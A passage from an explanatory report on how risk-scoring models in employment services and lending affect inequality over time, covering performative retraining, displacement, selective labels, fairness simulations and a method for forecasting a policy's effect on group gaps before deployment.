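where ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable point by at least a factor of εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining can go back and forth forever. In their simplest counterexample, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more and 1 if it predicts less, so the retrained models predict 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

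Allocation rules can easily break the condition on ε. A very small change in the model can move a person's score from just below a cutoff to just above it, and that person then gets a course instead of none.

### Changes in places, files and other people's chances

A new scoring system changes who gets which programme. Zezulka and Genin call this the algorithmic effect:

P_before(D = d | A = a, X = x) ≠ P_after(D = d | A = a, X = x)

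Here D is the programme, A is the protected attribute and X is the rest of the file. This effect is intended, and a service can largely predict it from its own allocation rule.

The feedback effect is a change in the files of people who register later, so that P_before(A = a, X = x) ≠ P_after(A = a, X = x). A woman who found work after a course returns with a better work history than she would have had without it. Her file also records the course, and the Austrian formula counted that against people. Zezulka adds in *Fairness After Intervention* that a service has to ask whether such changes settle down or continue.

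Zezulka and Genin assume no feedback effect in their Swiss study. They admit that this is strictly false, but hope the effect is small because far more people are employed than unemployed, so the employment service's decisions barely change the workforce from which new jobseekers come. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the same people often return, and the service's earlier decisions then affect their history with it, which mattered most to the German model's predictions.

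Displacement occurs when people who get help take jobs that others would have had, which changes the outcomes of people who never got any help. The best evidence comes from a French trial in Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* Private agencies gave intensive job-search help to people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had been out of stable work for at least six months. A caseworker was supposed to meet each person every week, and the agencies earned most of their fee only if the person found a lasting job and kept it.

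Crépon and colleagues randomised twice so that they could detect any harm to jobseekers who weren't offered help. An ordinary trial would have missed it, because it would have compared those jobseekers only with people in the same town who were offered help. They sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar areas, and within each group they drew lots to decide which area would offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its eligible jobseekers. They then drew lots among the jobseekers in each area to decide who would get an offer. Most of their analysis covers 11,806 people who answered a survey eight months later and hadn't reported having a job at the start.

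| Comparison after eight months | Difference in the share with a long-term job |
|---|---|
| People offered help and people not offered it, in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| People not offered help in those areas and people in areas without the programme | −2.1 points |
| People offered help and people in areas without the programme | about +0.4 points |

So most of the apparent benefit came from other jobseekers' losses. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports that in very competitive job markets, people not offered help did 7.7 points worse than people in areas without the programme. The gains of those offered help had disappeared after twelve months.

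The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level. If displacement caused it, it should have grown with the share of people offered help, but it didn't clearly do so. Crépon and colleagues think the trial may have been too small to detect such a pattern. On the other hand, they had no data on older or less educated jobseekers, who may also have lost jobs to the graduates.

In *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025) found displacement in a similar two-level experiment in Sweden. People who got help did better mainly because caseworkers told them about suitable vacancies, so they applied earlier. The researchers' 2019 working paper describes the displacement as substantial and reports higher unemployment among people who weren't treated.

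Both experiments tested help with job search. Training might displace fewer people if it prepares trainees for jobs that employers can't otherwise fill. But Crépon and colleagues cite a French study in which training for young people worked less well where a larger share of them received it, which could be a sign of displacement. This is another reason to doubt the gains that the Swiss and Flemish estimates imply for a large expansion.

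### Outcomes the service never sees

An employment service can't observe the same person both with and without training, so it learns how people fare without training only from those it didn't train. This is the selective labels problem. It is worse for banks: in the lending model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), the bank may never learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

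The effect on the next model depends on the allocation rule. If a service trains everyone above a certain score, it gets no new evidence of how such people would fare without training. If it instead excludes everyone above a certain score, it gets no new evidence of how much training would help them, so it can't find out if excluding them was a mistake.

Inconsistent caseworkers send some people to training but not others with the same file, which lets researchers compare the two groups. A strict rule treats people with the same file more consistently, but it also removes this comparison.

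### Two groups over several rounds

Suppose groups U and V are equally large. Without training, 60% of U and 45% of V become long-term unemployed. The service has enough training places for one group, gives them to the group with the higher risk score, and retrains its model each round on the previous round's records. New people register each round, and each group's risk without training stays the same.

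If training lowers the risk by 10 points, the service trains U in the first round and records a risk of 50% for U and 45% for V. U still has the higher score, so it keeps its places in every later round, but the model now understates U's need by 10 points.

If training lowers the risk by 20 points, it brings U's recorded risk below V's.

| Round | Score of U | Score of V | Who gets the places | Recorded risk of U | Recorded risk of V |
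|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | U | 40% | 45% |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | V | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 60% | 25% | U | 40% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | 45% | V | 60% | 25% |

The places switch groups every round because the service treats its own success with U as evidence that U no longer needs help, although without training U's risk would still be 15 points higher than V's. The average risk across both groups is 42.5% in every round, but the gap between them changes. V's risk is 5 points higher than U's when U gets the places, and U's is 35 points higher than V's when V gets them.

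Displacement makes switching more likely. If training lowers U's risk by g points and raises V's by d points because U's members take some of V's jobs, then U keeps its places only if

60 − g > 45 + d, or g + d < 15

A gain of 10 points is then enough to make the places switch if V's risk rises by more than 5 points.

Training the model on more past rounds makes switching rarer. Suppose the service uses all its records, which begin one round before the programme. With a gain of 20 points, U keeps the places for three rounds before its average recorded risk falls to 45%, the same as V's. In the long run U gets the places in about seven rounds out of eight. But the scores still don't show how the groups would fare without training.

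Now suppose the service considers anyone with a risk above 55% hopeless and gives the places to V, and training lowers V's risk by 10 points. The records show 60% for U and 35% for V, so the gap has grown from 15 points to 25. The next model gives U a score of 60% again, and the service again excludes U. The prediction for U was correct, but this doesn't justify the policy, because the prediction was only about how U would fare without training. If training would also have lowered U's risk by 10 points, giving U the places would have cut the gap to 5 points, and the service couldn't learn this from the new records.

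Feedback would widen the gap further. Suppose that for every 10 points a group's recorded risk is below its starting level, its untreated risk in the next round is 2 points below that level, because more of its members return with a good work history. If the service excludes U, the gap grows from 25 points to 27 in the next round and settles at 27.5. If it trains U instead, the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3 and settles at 2.5.

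These examples exaggerate how fast the records change, because the service trains a whole group at once. If it trained only a share p of U and the gain were 20 points, U's recorded risk would be (60 − 20p)%, which is below V's 45% only if p is more than 75%. Few services could train that much of a large group. But a strict ranking gives the places to the people with the highest scores, so p can be close to 100% among them even if the service trains few people overall.

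### How a fair model can fail a fairness test

Performativity also affects fairness measures that compare predictions with outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, proved that a model that meets such a measure in its training data will generally stop meeting it once people act on its predictions. This can happen even if the population doesn't change.

Zezulka and Genin's proof assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment, which rules out displacement. It also assumes that the people who register have the same characteristics and potential outcomes before and after the service adopts the model, and that only the chance of training, πₜ(x), changes over time. The recorded risk at time t is then r₀(x) − πₜ(x)g(x), the untreated risk minus the part that training removed, where x includes everything that influences both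 who gets training and how they fare. If the model changes the chance of training, it also changes the recorded risk. When this shifts the error rates of two groups by different amounts, rates that were equal become unequal. Zezulka and Genin present this inequality as a necessary result, but Mishler and Dalmasso claim only that it happens if the rates change differently for the two groups.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men become long-term unemployed before a service acts on its model. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who become long-term unemployed and 20% of those who don't. The service then offers a course to the people the model flags. The course prevents long-term unemployment for half of the participants who would otherwise have experienced it, and harms nobody.

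| | True positive rate, women | True positive rate, men | False positive rate, women | False positive rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the service acts on the flags | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| All flagged people take the course | 67% | 67% | 43% | 37% |
| All flagged men but only half of the flagged women take it | 75% | 67% | 33% | 37% |

When everyone flagged takes the course, the true positive rates fall but stay equal, because the course helps the same proportion of women and men. The false positive rates become unequal. The course helps 20 women and 16 men avoid long-term unemployment, and all of them appear in the records as wrongly flagged. If half of the flagged women can't attend, perhaps because the course clashes with childcare, the true positive rates become unequal too. An auditor who looked only at these figures could blame the model, even though it hasn't changed.

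Statistical parity doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on outcomes. For the same population, the model flags 50 women and 44 men both before and after the course.

Mishler and Dalmasso simulate lending with a model that predicts who will become a homeowner. Its predictions are at first equally reliable for both sexes. Loan officers then approve more applicants from the poorer group whom the model rated unlikely to become homeowners. As they approve more of these applicants, their predictions turn out wrong more often and the model looks less fair. A lender that wanted to preserve its fairness score would have a reason not to help these people.

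Mishler and Dalmasso therefore propose defining error rates by the untreated outcome, Y(0). For the women and men, this would mean measuring the share the model flagged among people who would have become long-term unemployed without the course. That share is 80% for both groups in every row of the table, whoever takes the course. But the service can't observe Y(0) for the participants, so it has to estimate it.

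### Ways to break the loop, and what they cost

A service can build the same idea into its model by predicting the untreated risk r₀(x) instead of the risk in its records. In the example of the two groups, the model would then predict 60% for U and 45% for V in every round, and the places wouldn't switch. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, such a model is a stable point, although it doesn't have the lowest performative risk. That doesn't matter to a service that wants to know who needs help. But its managers have to accept a model that looks inaccurate, since it predicts 60% for people of whom 40% become long-term unemployed.

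The simplest way to build this model is to fit it only to people who had no programme. Those whose files usually lead to training get extra weight, because they stand in for the people the service trained. This works only if there are enough of them and if, as with the Swiss estimates, the records are complete. If caseworkers trained the more motivated members of U and didn't record motivation, the untrained members would make U's risk look too high. Displacement is also a problem, because it makes an untrained person's risk depend on how many other people the service trains.

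The service also has to record who got which programme, and these records can be ambiguous. In the Swiss records from 2003, the code for "no programme" covered both people the service had left without one and people who had found work before it could assign them one. Counting both groups as untreated would have made going without a programme look more effective than it was, so Zezulka and Genin estimated when each person would have started a programme and dropped 5,076 people who had found work before then.

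In Crépon and colleagues' trial in France, only 35% of the people assigned to the programme enrolled, so a record of offers alone would be a poor guide to who had help. About 45% of survey respondents said they already had a job when they were assigned, partly because the register was out of date. The register also often didn't show whether people who left it had found work or given up looking. Better records take caseworkers time, and they can't replace a comparison group where the service treats everyone alike.

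Assigning some places at random creates a comparison group. Suppose U and V have 100 members each, the service has 100 places, and training lowers everyone's risk of long-term unemployment by 20 points. If the service draws lots to move 10 of U's places to V, then on average two more people in U and two fewer in V become long-term unemployed. The total doesn't change, but U, the worse-off group, is harmed. If training lowers risk by only 5 points in V, the total rises by 1.5 people on average.

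Ten untrained people can't tell the service much. The standard error of an estimated risk of 60% is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

where n is the number of people. It is about 15 points for 10 people, as large as the gap between the groups, and about 5 points for 100. A small service would have to combine several years of lotteries, and the labour market might change in the meantime.

A lottery also raises a moral problem, because it can deny help to someone with a greater need. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail by tossing a coin, which would trouble most people. The objection is weaker when a service has far fewer places than applicants and must turn away people with nearly equal scores anyway. Drawing lots only among people close to the cutoff does little harm, but it provides no information about people at the very top of the risk range. Measuring displacement requires randomising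 whole areas, and Crépon and colleagues were still unsure, even with 235 areas, whether displacement grew with the size of the programme.

### What researchers have observed in practice

Displacement is the best documented of these effects in real employment services, thanks to the French and Swedish experiments. Neither experiment used risk scores to choose participants, so they show what happens when a service helps some jobseekers more than others, however it chooses them. The evidence for feedback is indirect. People return to the service, and models rely heavily on their past records, but this doesn't show how much a particular allocation rule changed those records. Researchers have simulated feedback in an artificial labour market.

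Research on retraining and on fairness after deployment is mostly theoretical. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real credit data, but they had to model how borrowers would respond. Mishler and Dalmasso used only proofs and simulated data. Researchers don't seem to have followed a real employment service through several retrainings to see whether its own programmes changed the scores. Flanders would be a good place to study this because its system recalibrates automatically.

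Recent work on long-term fairness examines whether a small unfairness fades or grows. Valdrighi and colleagues studied lenders who choose between policies that trade some profit for fairness. They found that a fairer policy can turn out better for both the lender and the disadvantaged group once its effects on borrowers are included. One version of the policy protects the worst-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate. This version does better if approving disadvantaged applicants on whom the lender just breaks even makes them cheaper to serve later than rejecting them would. The researchers found similar results in tests on American credit-score data, using assumed effects of repayment and default on later scores.

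An employment service may face the same choice if the people it excludes return with longer records of unemployment and need more expensive help. Comparing policies on old records would not include that cost. Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender aiming for accuracy can appear to gain because its applicants have become less creditworthy. This resembles the case of group U, whose exclusion made the service's prediction look right.

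Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, modelled a programme with few places that gives its participants a lasting advantage, using college admissions as their example. Two groups start out identical, and places go first to the people who are already best positioned. Chance alone creates gaps between the groups, especially in small populations. These gaps fade on average, but more slowly when the programme matters more to people's prospects. If members of the leading group get even a slight extra advantage, for instance through better contacts, the gap becomes permanent.

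The model does not include an employment service, and each time step is a generation. It is closest to what happens when caseworkers have to meet job-placement targets and choose people who would have found work anyway. A highest-risk-first rule gives places to people who have fallen behind, so the programme itself works against such a gap, as long as it helps them.

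## Simulating models with and without group membership over time

Without records from a real service that retrained its model several times, the closest evidence on how a model's use of group membership affects inequality over time comes from a simulation. In *Long-term dynamics of fairness*, Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2022) simulated an employment service loosely inspired by the Austrian one. They compared a model that uses group membership (aware) with one that does not (unaware).

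### An artificial labour market

Every person in the simulation has two skills, x₁ and x₂, and their total skill is the average of the two:

s = (x₁ + x₂) / 2

The service sees only x₁, which stands for things like education and work history. The hidden skill x₂ stands for what a detailed CV, a test or an interview would reveal. The visible skill follows the same bell curve in both groups, with an average of 0 and a maximum of 2. The hidden skill depends on the group:

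x₂ = ½ [2(A − ½) + ε]

Here A is 0 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for the privileged group, each half of the population, and ε is a random draw from the same kind of bell curve. Hidden skill therefore averages −0.5 in the disadvantaged group and +0.5 in the privileged group. Total skill differs by 0.5 on average, but if you pick one person from each group at random, the disadvantaged person has more total skill about a quarter of the time.

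Employers see both skills. In each time step, a jobseeker finds work with probability

P(job) = 1 / (1 + e^−(10s + b))

(The printed formula and the parameter list are inconsistent about two symbols, so the calculations here use 10 as the steepness, as the list describes it.) With no employer bias, b is 0, and the chance is 8% for someone with a skill of −0.25, 50% at 0 and 92% at +0.25. With biased employers, b is +1 for the privileged group and −1 for the other, so someone with the average skill of 0 has a 73% chance in the privileged group and a 27% chance in the other.

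The pool holds 10,000 jobseekers. People leave for good when they find work or after failing to find it for 100 steps, and newcomers from an unchanging background population replace them. The simulation runs for 400 steps without any help for jobseekers. It discards the first 200 steps and uses the other 200 as the service's first training data. After that, the service adds each person who finds a job to its record, so the record gradually fills with people it has already helped.

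The prediction model is a logistic regression that estimates the chance that a jobseeker will need more than ten steps to find work. This estimate is used to classify each person as low-prospect or high-prospect. The aware version uses x₁ and A, and the unaware version uses only x₁.

Each round of help moves both skills closer to the maximum of 2:

new skill = old skill + k(2 − old skill)

Normally k is 0.002, so one round adds 0.004 to a skill of 0 and 0.006 to a skill of −1. High-prospect people get one round and are back on the labour market in the next step. Low-prospect people get six rounds but spend five steps off the market. Both groups therefore get rounds at the same pace, but low-prospect people get six times as many for each chance at a job.

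Scher and colleagues tested four ways of handing out this help.

| Scenario | Who gets help |
|---|---|
| Balanced | Everyone |
| Only low | People the model rates low-prospect |
| Only high | People the model rates high-prospect |
| Errors penalised | Everyone, but it works half as well for high-prospect people whom the model rates low-prospect |

A simulation in the appendix also halves the help for low-prospect people whom the model rates high-prospect. The "only low" scenario resembles a rule that helps the highest-risk people first. Because the model gives only two ratings, the simulation can't represent a rule that prioritizes the middle band, as Austria planned.

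### One jobseeker with average visible skill

Suppose a woman from the disadvantaged group registers with a visible skill of 0. The unaware model's only input is her visible skill. People with her visible skill have an average total skill of 0, and about 24% of them would need more than ten steps to find work if employers were unbiased and nobody got help.

The aware model also uses her group. People in that group with her visible skill have an average total skill of −0.25, and about 46% of them would need more than ten steps. For a man from the privileged group with the same visible skill, the average is +0.25 and the share is below 3%.

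The aware model is right about the averages, but about one in seven women like her have above-average total skill, because their hidden skill is much higher than their group's average. The model can't identify them. In effect, a disadvantaged person needs a visible skill about 1 point higher than a privileged person's to get the same rating. One point is roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth.

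### What happened to the gap

Scher and colleagues measured the gap in average total skill between the two groups among current jobseekers, including those who were off the market while getting help. They ran every combination ten times and averaged the results.

| | Unaware model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased employers | Almost no change in any scenario | Gap narrows in all four, least in "only high" |
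| Biased employers | Almost no change, except that the gap narrows in "only high" | Gap narrows in all four, least in "only high" |

The gap never closed, but in the three scenarios other than "only high", the aware model narrowed it by similar amounts, and by more when employers were biased.

The unaware model failed to narrow the gap because its inputs don't include the skill in which the groups differ. Newcomers from both groups have the same distribution of visible skill, so the model rates similar shares of each as low-prospect and they get similar help. The aware model rates many more disadvantaged people as low-prospect, so they get six rounds of help before their next chance at a job.

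This probably also explains why it hardly mattered whether the service helped everyone or only people with poor prospects. Scher and colleagues conclude that targeting has little long-term effect on inequality unless it favours people with good prospects. But even their balanced scenario involves targeting, because the model's rating still decides who gets the longer help.

### Why the gap can narrow without anyone catching up

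When employers were biased and only high-prospect people got help, the unaware model narrowed the gap, even though this help favoured the privileged group. Scher and colleagues attributed the narrowing to which privileged people left the pool. Help made many of them so skilled that they found work almost at once, and employer bias got those with middling skills hired quickly too. The privileged people who remained mostly had low skills, so the group's average skill fell.

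Suppose the pool contains three privileged people with skills of 0.6, 0 and −0.6, for an average of 0. If the first finds a job, the average of the other two is −0.3. The gap between the groups' averages shrinks by 0.3, although no disadvantaged person has gained any skill. This effect disappeared when Scher and colleagues let low-prospect people return to the market without a delay, so it also depends on keeping some people in the pool.

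The aware model's results may have the same problem. In the "only high" scenario, the gap narrows even though the model gives no help to the people it rates low-prospect, who are mostly disadvantaged, so extra help can't be the reason. More likely, the model keeps some capable disadvantaged people off the market for five steps at a time, which raises their group's average in the pool but leaves those people worse off than a job would.

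The pool of jobseekers also represents the population poorly. In the run that Scher and colleagues describe in detail, about 80% of jobseekers came from the disadvantaged group, which makes up half of the background population. To find out whether inequality had fallen, a service would have to follow people after they left the pool and compare their employment or wages.

### People rated low-prospect because of their group

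The aware model had a cost, which Scher and colleagues measured with the counterfactual fraction:

(people rated low-prospect who are really high-prospect and would be rated so in the other group) / (everyone rated low-prospect)

The fraction was roughly 10 to 20% with unbiased employers and about twice that with biased employers. For the unaware model it is always zero, because changing a person's group can't change a score that doesn't use it. The unaware model still makes mistakes about individuals, but this measure doesn't count them.

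When employers are unbiased, the people counted here are disadvantaged jobseekers with middling visible skill and good hidden skill. Like the one woman in seven, they are worse off because their group's average counts against them. They also spend five steps out of the job market, though many of them would have found work immediately.

Some of the increase under biased employers comes from how the measure defines "really high-prospect". Scher and colleagues estimate each person's real prospects from total skill alone, but when employers are biased, group also affects how long the search takes. For example, a disadvantaged person with a skill of −0.2 has a 5% chance of finding a job in each step and would need about 21 steps on average. A privileged person with the same skill has a 27% chance and would need about 4. If the skill-only estimate puts both of them in the high-prospect group, the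 aware model's low rating for the disadvantaged person counts as an error, although it correctly predicts a long search. She still gets the low rating because of her group, and the employers are at fault for that.

Scher and colleagues also compared the models on equal opportunity:

EO = TNR(privileged) − TNR(disadvantaged)

"Negative" here means low-prospect, so the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of truly low-prospect people whom the model rates low-prospect. This is the same as the true positive rate of a model that flags high-risk people. The paper's text instead describes the share of low-prospect ratings that are correct.

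By the formula, the unaware model was slightly better at finding low-prospect people in the privileged group, and the aware model was better at finding them in the disadvantaged group. Scher and colleagues call the second result worse for the privileged group. That's true in the "only low" scenario, where low-prospect people the model misses get no help. In the "only high" scenario, the low-prospect people it misses do get help, so the same result favours the privileged group.

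The simulated service therefore has to choose between a smaller gap and fewer people scored lower because of their group. Scher and colleagues suggest that a service could aim for the smaller gap and add checks to catch people the model misclassifies.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Putting the whole group gap in the hidden skill helps the aware model most. If the gap were in the visible skill, the unaware model would capture it, and group membership would add nothing. The visible skill in the simulation is also unrelated to group membership, so the unaware model has no proxies to use. Real models have many, which is probably one reason adding gender and nationality barely improved the German models. The difference between the two simulated models is therefore probably much larger than it would be in a service with detailed records, but it may be closer to the difference in a service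 that has little information about its clients.

In the simulation, each person's chance of work depends only on their own skill and group, so nobody takes a job that someone else would have got. Displacement like that in the French experiment would reduce the benefit of helping the disadvantaged group, and some of the people displaced might belong to the same group.

The simulation also assumes unlimited programme places. In the German case that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied, the service could prioritise only a limited number of jobseekers. Under such a limit, moving more disadvantaged people into the group that gets longer help would take places from others, whose losses would be part of the trade-off.

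The simulation assumes that help always works, and that it works best for the people with the least skill. This is close to the monotonicity condition, which Flemish orientation training failed to meet. If the longer help did nothing, the model that uses group membership would mainly keep disadvantaged people out of work for longer.

The gap could never close permanently, because newcomers always come from a population in which the groups differ by 0.5. People who find work never return, so their better skills don't show up in later cohorts. The simulation therefore leaves out most of the feedback effect and may understate how much several years of training could achieve.

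Employer bias is also fixed in the model, so employers penalise disadvantaged people just as much after their skills improve. They also ignore how long someone has been out of work, although in reality long unemployment can make employers less willing to hire a person.

All the data are synthetic. Scher and colleagues chose parameters so that the simulation would stabilize, not to match a particular country, and they call the study a proof of concept. It is good evidence that a model's effect on a gap can't be determined just by looking at its inputs, but the figure of 10 to 20% isn't a forecast for any real service.

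### Earlier models of delayed effects

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models a labor market in which workers and employers react to each other. Two groups have the same range of ability, but one has a worse reputation, meaning that a smaller share of its members do good work in skilled jobs. Members of that group find it harder to gain the same qualifications, for example because they have fewer resources. Firms hire for temporary jobs based on applicants' qualifications, then for permanent jobs based on their past work.

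If firms set the same bar for everyone, only the most able members of the disadvantaged group find it worthwhile to qualify. Few of them get skilled jobs, so the group's reputation stays poor, qualifications stay hard to get and the gap persists. Hu and Chen then require firms to hire equal shares of both groups for temporary jobs. More disadvantaged workers build good records, the group's reputation improves and the next generation finds it easier to qualify. Eventually the groups become equal and firms would hire equal shares even without the rule. Hu and Chen prove that when demand for skilled workers isn't yet met, this outcome is better for the disadvantaged group than group-blind hiring and no worse for the other group.

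In both models, ignoring group membership leaves the gap in place. When group membership is used, the gap closes in Hu and Chen's model because hiring changes the conditions that produced it. This result depends on their claim that a group's reputation affects its members' costs. If that effect were weak, equality would take much longer. In the simulated employment service, the background population stays the same.

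Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that lending can also harm the group it is meant to help. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The outcome curve plots the change in a group's average score against the share of its members who get loans. The curve rises at first, then falls, and can drop below zero, meaning that lending lowers the group's average score.

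In an invented example, 100 people belong to a disadvantaged group. Twenty of them have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. Repaying adds 1 point to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 2, so a loan changes the score by 3ρ − 2 on average, where ρ is the chance of repaying.

| Share of the group with a loan | Total change in credit scores |
|---|---|
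| 20% | +14 |
| 40% | +16 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | −8 |

If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it lends only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, which is 20% of the disadvantaged group. Suppose 70% of the other group have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. A rule that requires equal lending rates can then help or harm the disadvantaged group, depending on the size of the other group. If the other group is twice as large, the bank's most profitable option is to lend to 40% of each group, and the disadvantaged group does better than before. If it is ten times as large, the bank would lose too much by cutting loans to that group, so it lends to 70% of each group, and the disadvantaged group's scores fall.

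Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen in general. Equalising true positive rates can also help or harm, and in some cases it gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a bank seeking only profit would. If the bank underestimates that group's ability to repay, it lends to too few of its members, and fairness rules then help in more cases. When the effects of a loan are known, they suggest choosing the loans that raise the group's scores most for a limited loss of profit. This resembles a largest-gain rule for one group.

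In Scher and colleagues' model, the employment service can't harm people's skills in this way, because its help never lowers them. In real employment services the main danger is lock-in, so an equal-shares rule can do harm by sending too many people with good prospects on courses.

### What later simulations add

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) goes beyond Liu and colleagues' single step and follows groups until their qualifications settle. It found that the same fairness rule can have opposite long-run effects, depending on how decisions change people's later qualifications. A service would have to know how its own programmes change qualifications before relying on such a rule.

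Simulated jobseekers also keep trying however the service treats them. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption in a simulation of lending, where people who were repeatedly refused loans gradually stopped applying. The lender learned by trial and error, under one of two fairness goals. Under equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among creditworthy applicants, the lender met the goal early and then behaved like one seeking only profit. Between 15 and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender was instead penalised for the gap in average wealth between groups, it served nearly everyone, closed the gap and still made about two thirds of the maximum profit.

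This supports measuring inequality by what happens to people, not just by the decisions made about them. But in this simulator a default doesn't harm the borrower, so lending to nearly everyone can't hurt borrowers as it does in Liu and colleagues' model. An employment service that turned people away might also stop having data on them, because they might stop registering.

Missing people can distort the fairness measures too. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, studied decision-makers who learn outcomes only for the people they accept. Measuring the gap only among accepted people can hide it completely: equal opportunity always looks perfect there, because everyone in the comparison was accepted. The decision-maker can instead predict the missing outcomes, but then

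observed gap = true gap + r₁e₁ − r₀e₀

where the gap is the difference in the share of each group that is qualified, r is the share of a group that the decision-maker rejects, and e is how far the predictions for those people are too high on average. If the predictions are 10 points too high in both groups, and the decision-maker rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, the observed gap is wrong by 4 points. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore trained a policy to limit this error as well as the observed gap. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as one that knew every outcome.

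The record in Scher and colleagues' simulation has a similar gap, because it contains only people who found a job. Without help, about 15% of disadvantaged people with average visible skill would still be looking after 100 steps and would leave unrecorded. About 36% of those who found a job would have searched for more than ten steps, compared with 46% when the people who left are included. Almost no privileged people with the same visible skill would be missing, so the aware model at first underestimates how much worse the disadvantaged group's prospects are.

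## Forecasting the effect on inequality before deployment

Zezulka and Genin argue that an employment service should use its own records to forecast how a scoring system would affect inequality before putting it to use. The service can't learn from an artificial labour market what the system would do to its own jobseekers. Their standard, prospective fairness, compares current inequality with what it will probably be once the scores inform decisions. A system does badly if it is likely to widen a gap that matters.

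Most fairness measures are retrospective, because developers compute them after training a model and before anyone acts on its scores. Statistical parity and equal opportunity compare groups, individual fairness requires similar scores for similar people, and causal fairness restricts how gender may influence a score. Mishler and Dalmasso proved that group measures that depend on outcomes generally stop holding once a service acts on the scores. Individual and causal fairness may still hold, but they also describe only the scores. A score affects whether a woman finds work only through the decision someone bases on it, so the gender gap in long-term unemployment can grow while the scores stay fair by these measures.

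Zezulka and Genin don't claim that there is one correct measure of inequality. Their main examples use the gender gap in long-term unemployment:

gap = P(Y = 1 | woman) − P(Y = 1 | man)

### The formula

The service knows the gap under its present policy. Zezulka and Genin proved that, under five assumptions, it can also calculate each group's rate under a new policy:

P_after(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P_before(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x, D = d) × P_before(X = x | A = a) × P_after(D = d | A = a, X = x)

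The sum runs over every combination of file x and programme d that the new policy would produce in group a. The first factor is how often people in the group with that file and that programme became long-term unemployed. The second is how common the file is in the group. Both come from existing records. The third is the chance that the new policy gives the programme to someone with that file, which the service has to assume. For example, if a computer applied a middle-band rule without exceptions, the chance would be 1 for everyone between the two cutoffs and 0 for everyone else.

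Suppose equal numbers of women and men register. Little schooling is more common among the women, at 60% compared with 40% of the men, and these are the rates of long-term unemployment:

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Little schooling | 60% | 40% |
| More schooling | 30% | 25% |

The service has training places for 40% of all jobseekers. If it hands them out at random, everyone has a 40% chance of a place. The rate for people with little schooling is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%, and for the others it is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 25% = 28%. The rates by gender follow:

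- women: 0.6 × 52% + 0.4 × 28% = 42.4%
- men: 0.4 × 52% + 0.6 × 28% = 37.6%

The service could instead reserve the places for jobseekers with little schooling, or for those with more. Each group is half of all jobseekers, so the places would cover 80% of whichever group the service chose.

| Who gets the places | Women | Men | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48.0% | 42.0% | 6.0 points | 45.0% |
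| People drawn at random | 42.4% | 37.6% | 4.8 points | 40.0% |
| People with little schooling | 38.4% | 35.6% | 2.8 points | 37.0% |
| People with more schooling | 46.4% | 39.6% | 6.8 points | 43.0% |

None of these policies uses gender. The gap changes because the women and men differ in schooling, and in this example it is always a fifth of the difference between the rates for the two schooling levels. Reserving the places for people with more schooling helps both women and men compared with no training, but widens the gap. Reserving them for people with little schooling gives the best result on both counts, but only because the course helps those people more.

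### What has to be true for the forecast to work

The formula depends on these assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The outcome in a person's record belongs to the programme in that record. This fails if people drop out of a course that their file says they took, or if one label covers very different courses.
- **Unconfoundedness.** The records contain everything that influenced both who got which programme and how people fared. This fails if caseworkers sent their keenest clients on courses and wrote nothing down about keenness.
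- **No unprecedented decisions.** The new policy gives a programme only to kinds of people who sometimes got it before. If no woman ever took the welding course, the records can't show what it would do for women.
- **Stable effects.** Each programme works as well as it did before for people with the same file. This fails if a course grows so fast that the teaching gets worse, or if its graduates take jobs from other jobseekers.
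- **No feedback.** The people who register have the same mix of characteristics as before. This fails if earlier training changes the files of people who return.

The proof splits a group's future rate by file and programme. Without feedback, the old records give the right mix of files. If the records are consistent and unconfounded and the effects are stable, past outcomes can stand in for future ones. The ban on unprecedented decisions guarantees that such past outcomes exist.

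A false assumption can cause a large error in the forecast. In the schooling example, suppose that 40% of the people with little schooling had training in the past, and that they were the motivated ones, who would have had a 50% risk without it. The course then lowers risk by 10 points, not 20. If the service reserves its places for people with little schooling, the gap will be 3.6 points instead of the predicted 2.8. Suppose instead that the records are complete but the course becomes half as effective when it expands. The same policy will then leave a gap of 4.4 points. In both cases the gap is still smaller than if places were assigned at random, so the forecast ranks the policies correctly but overstates the benefit.

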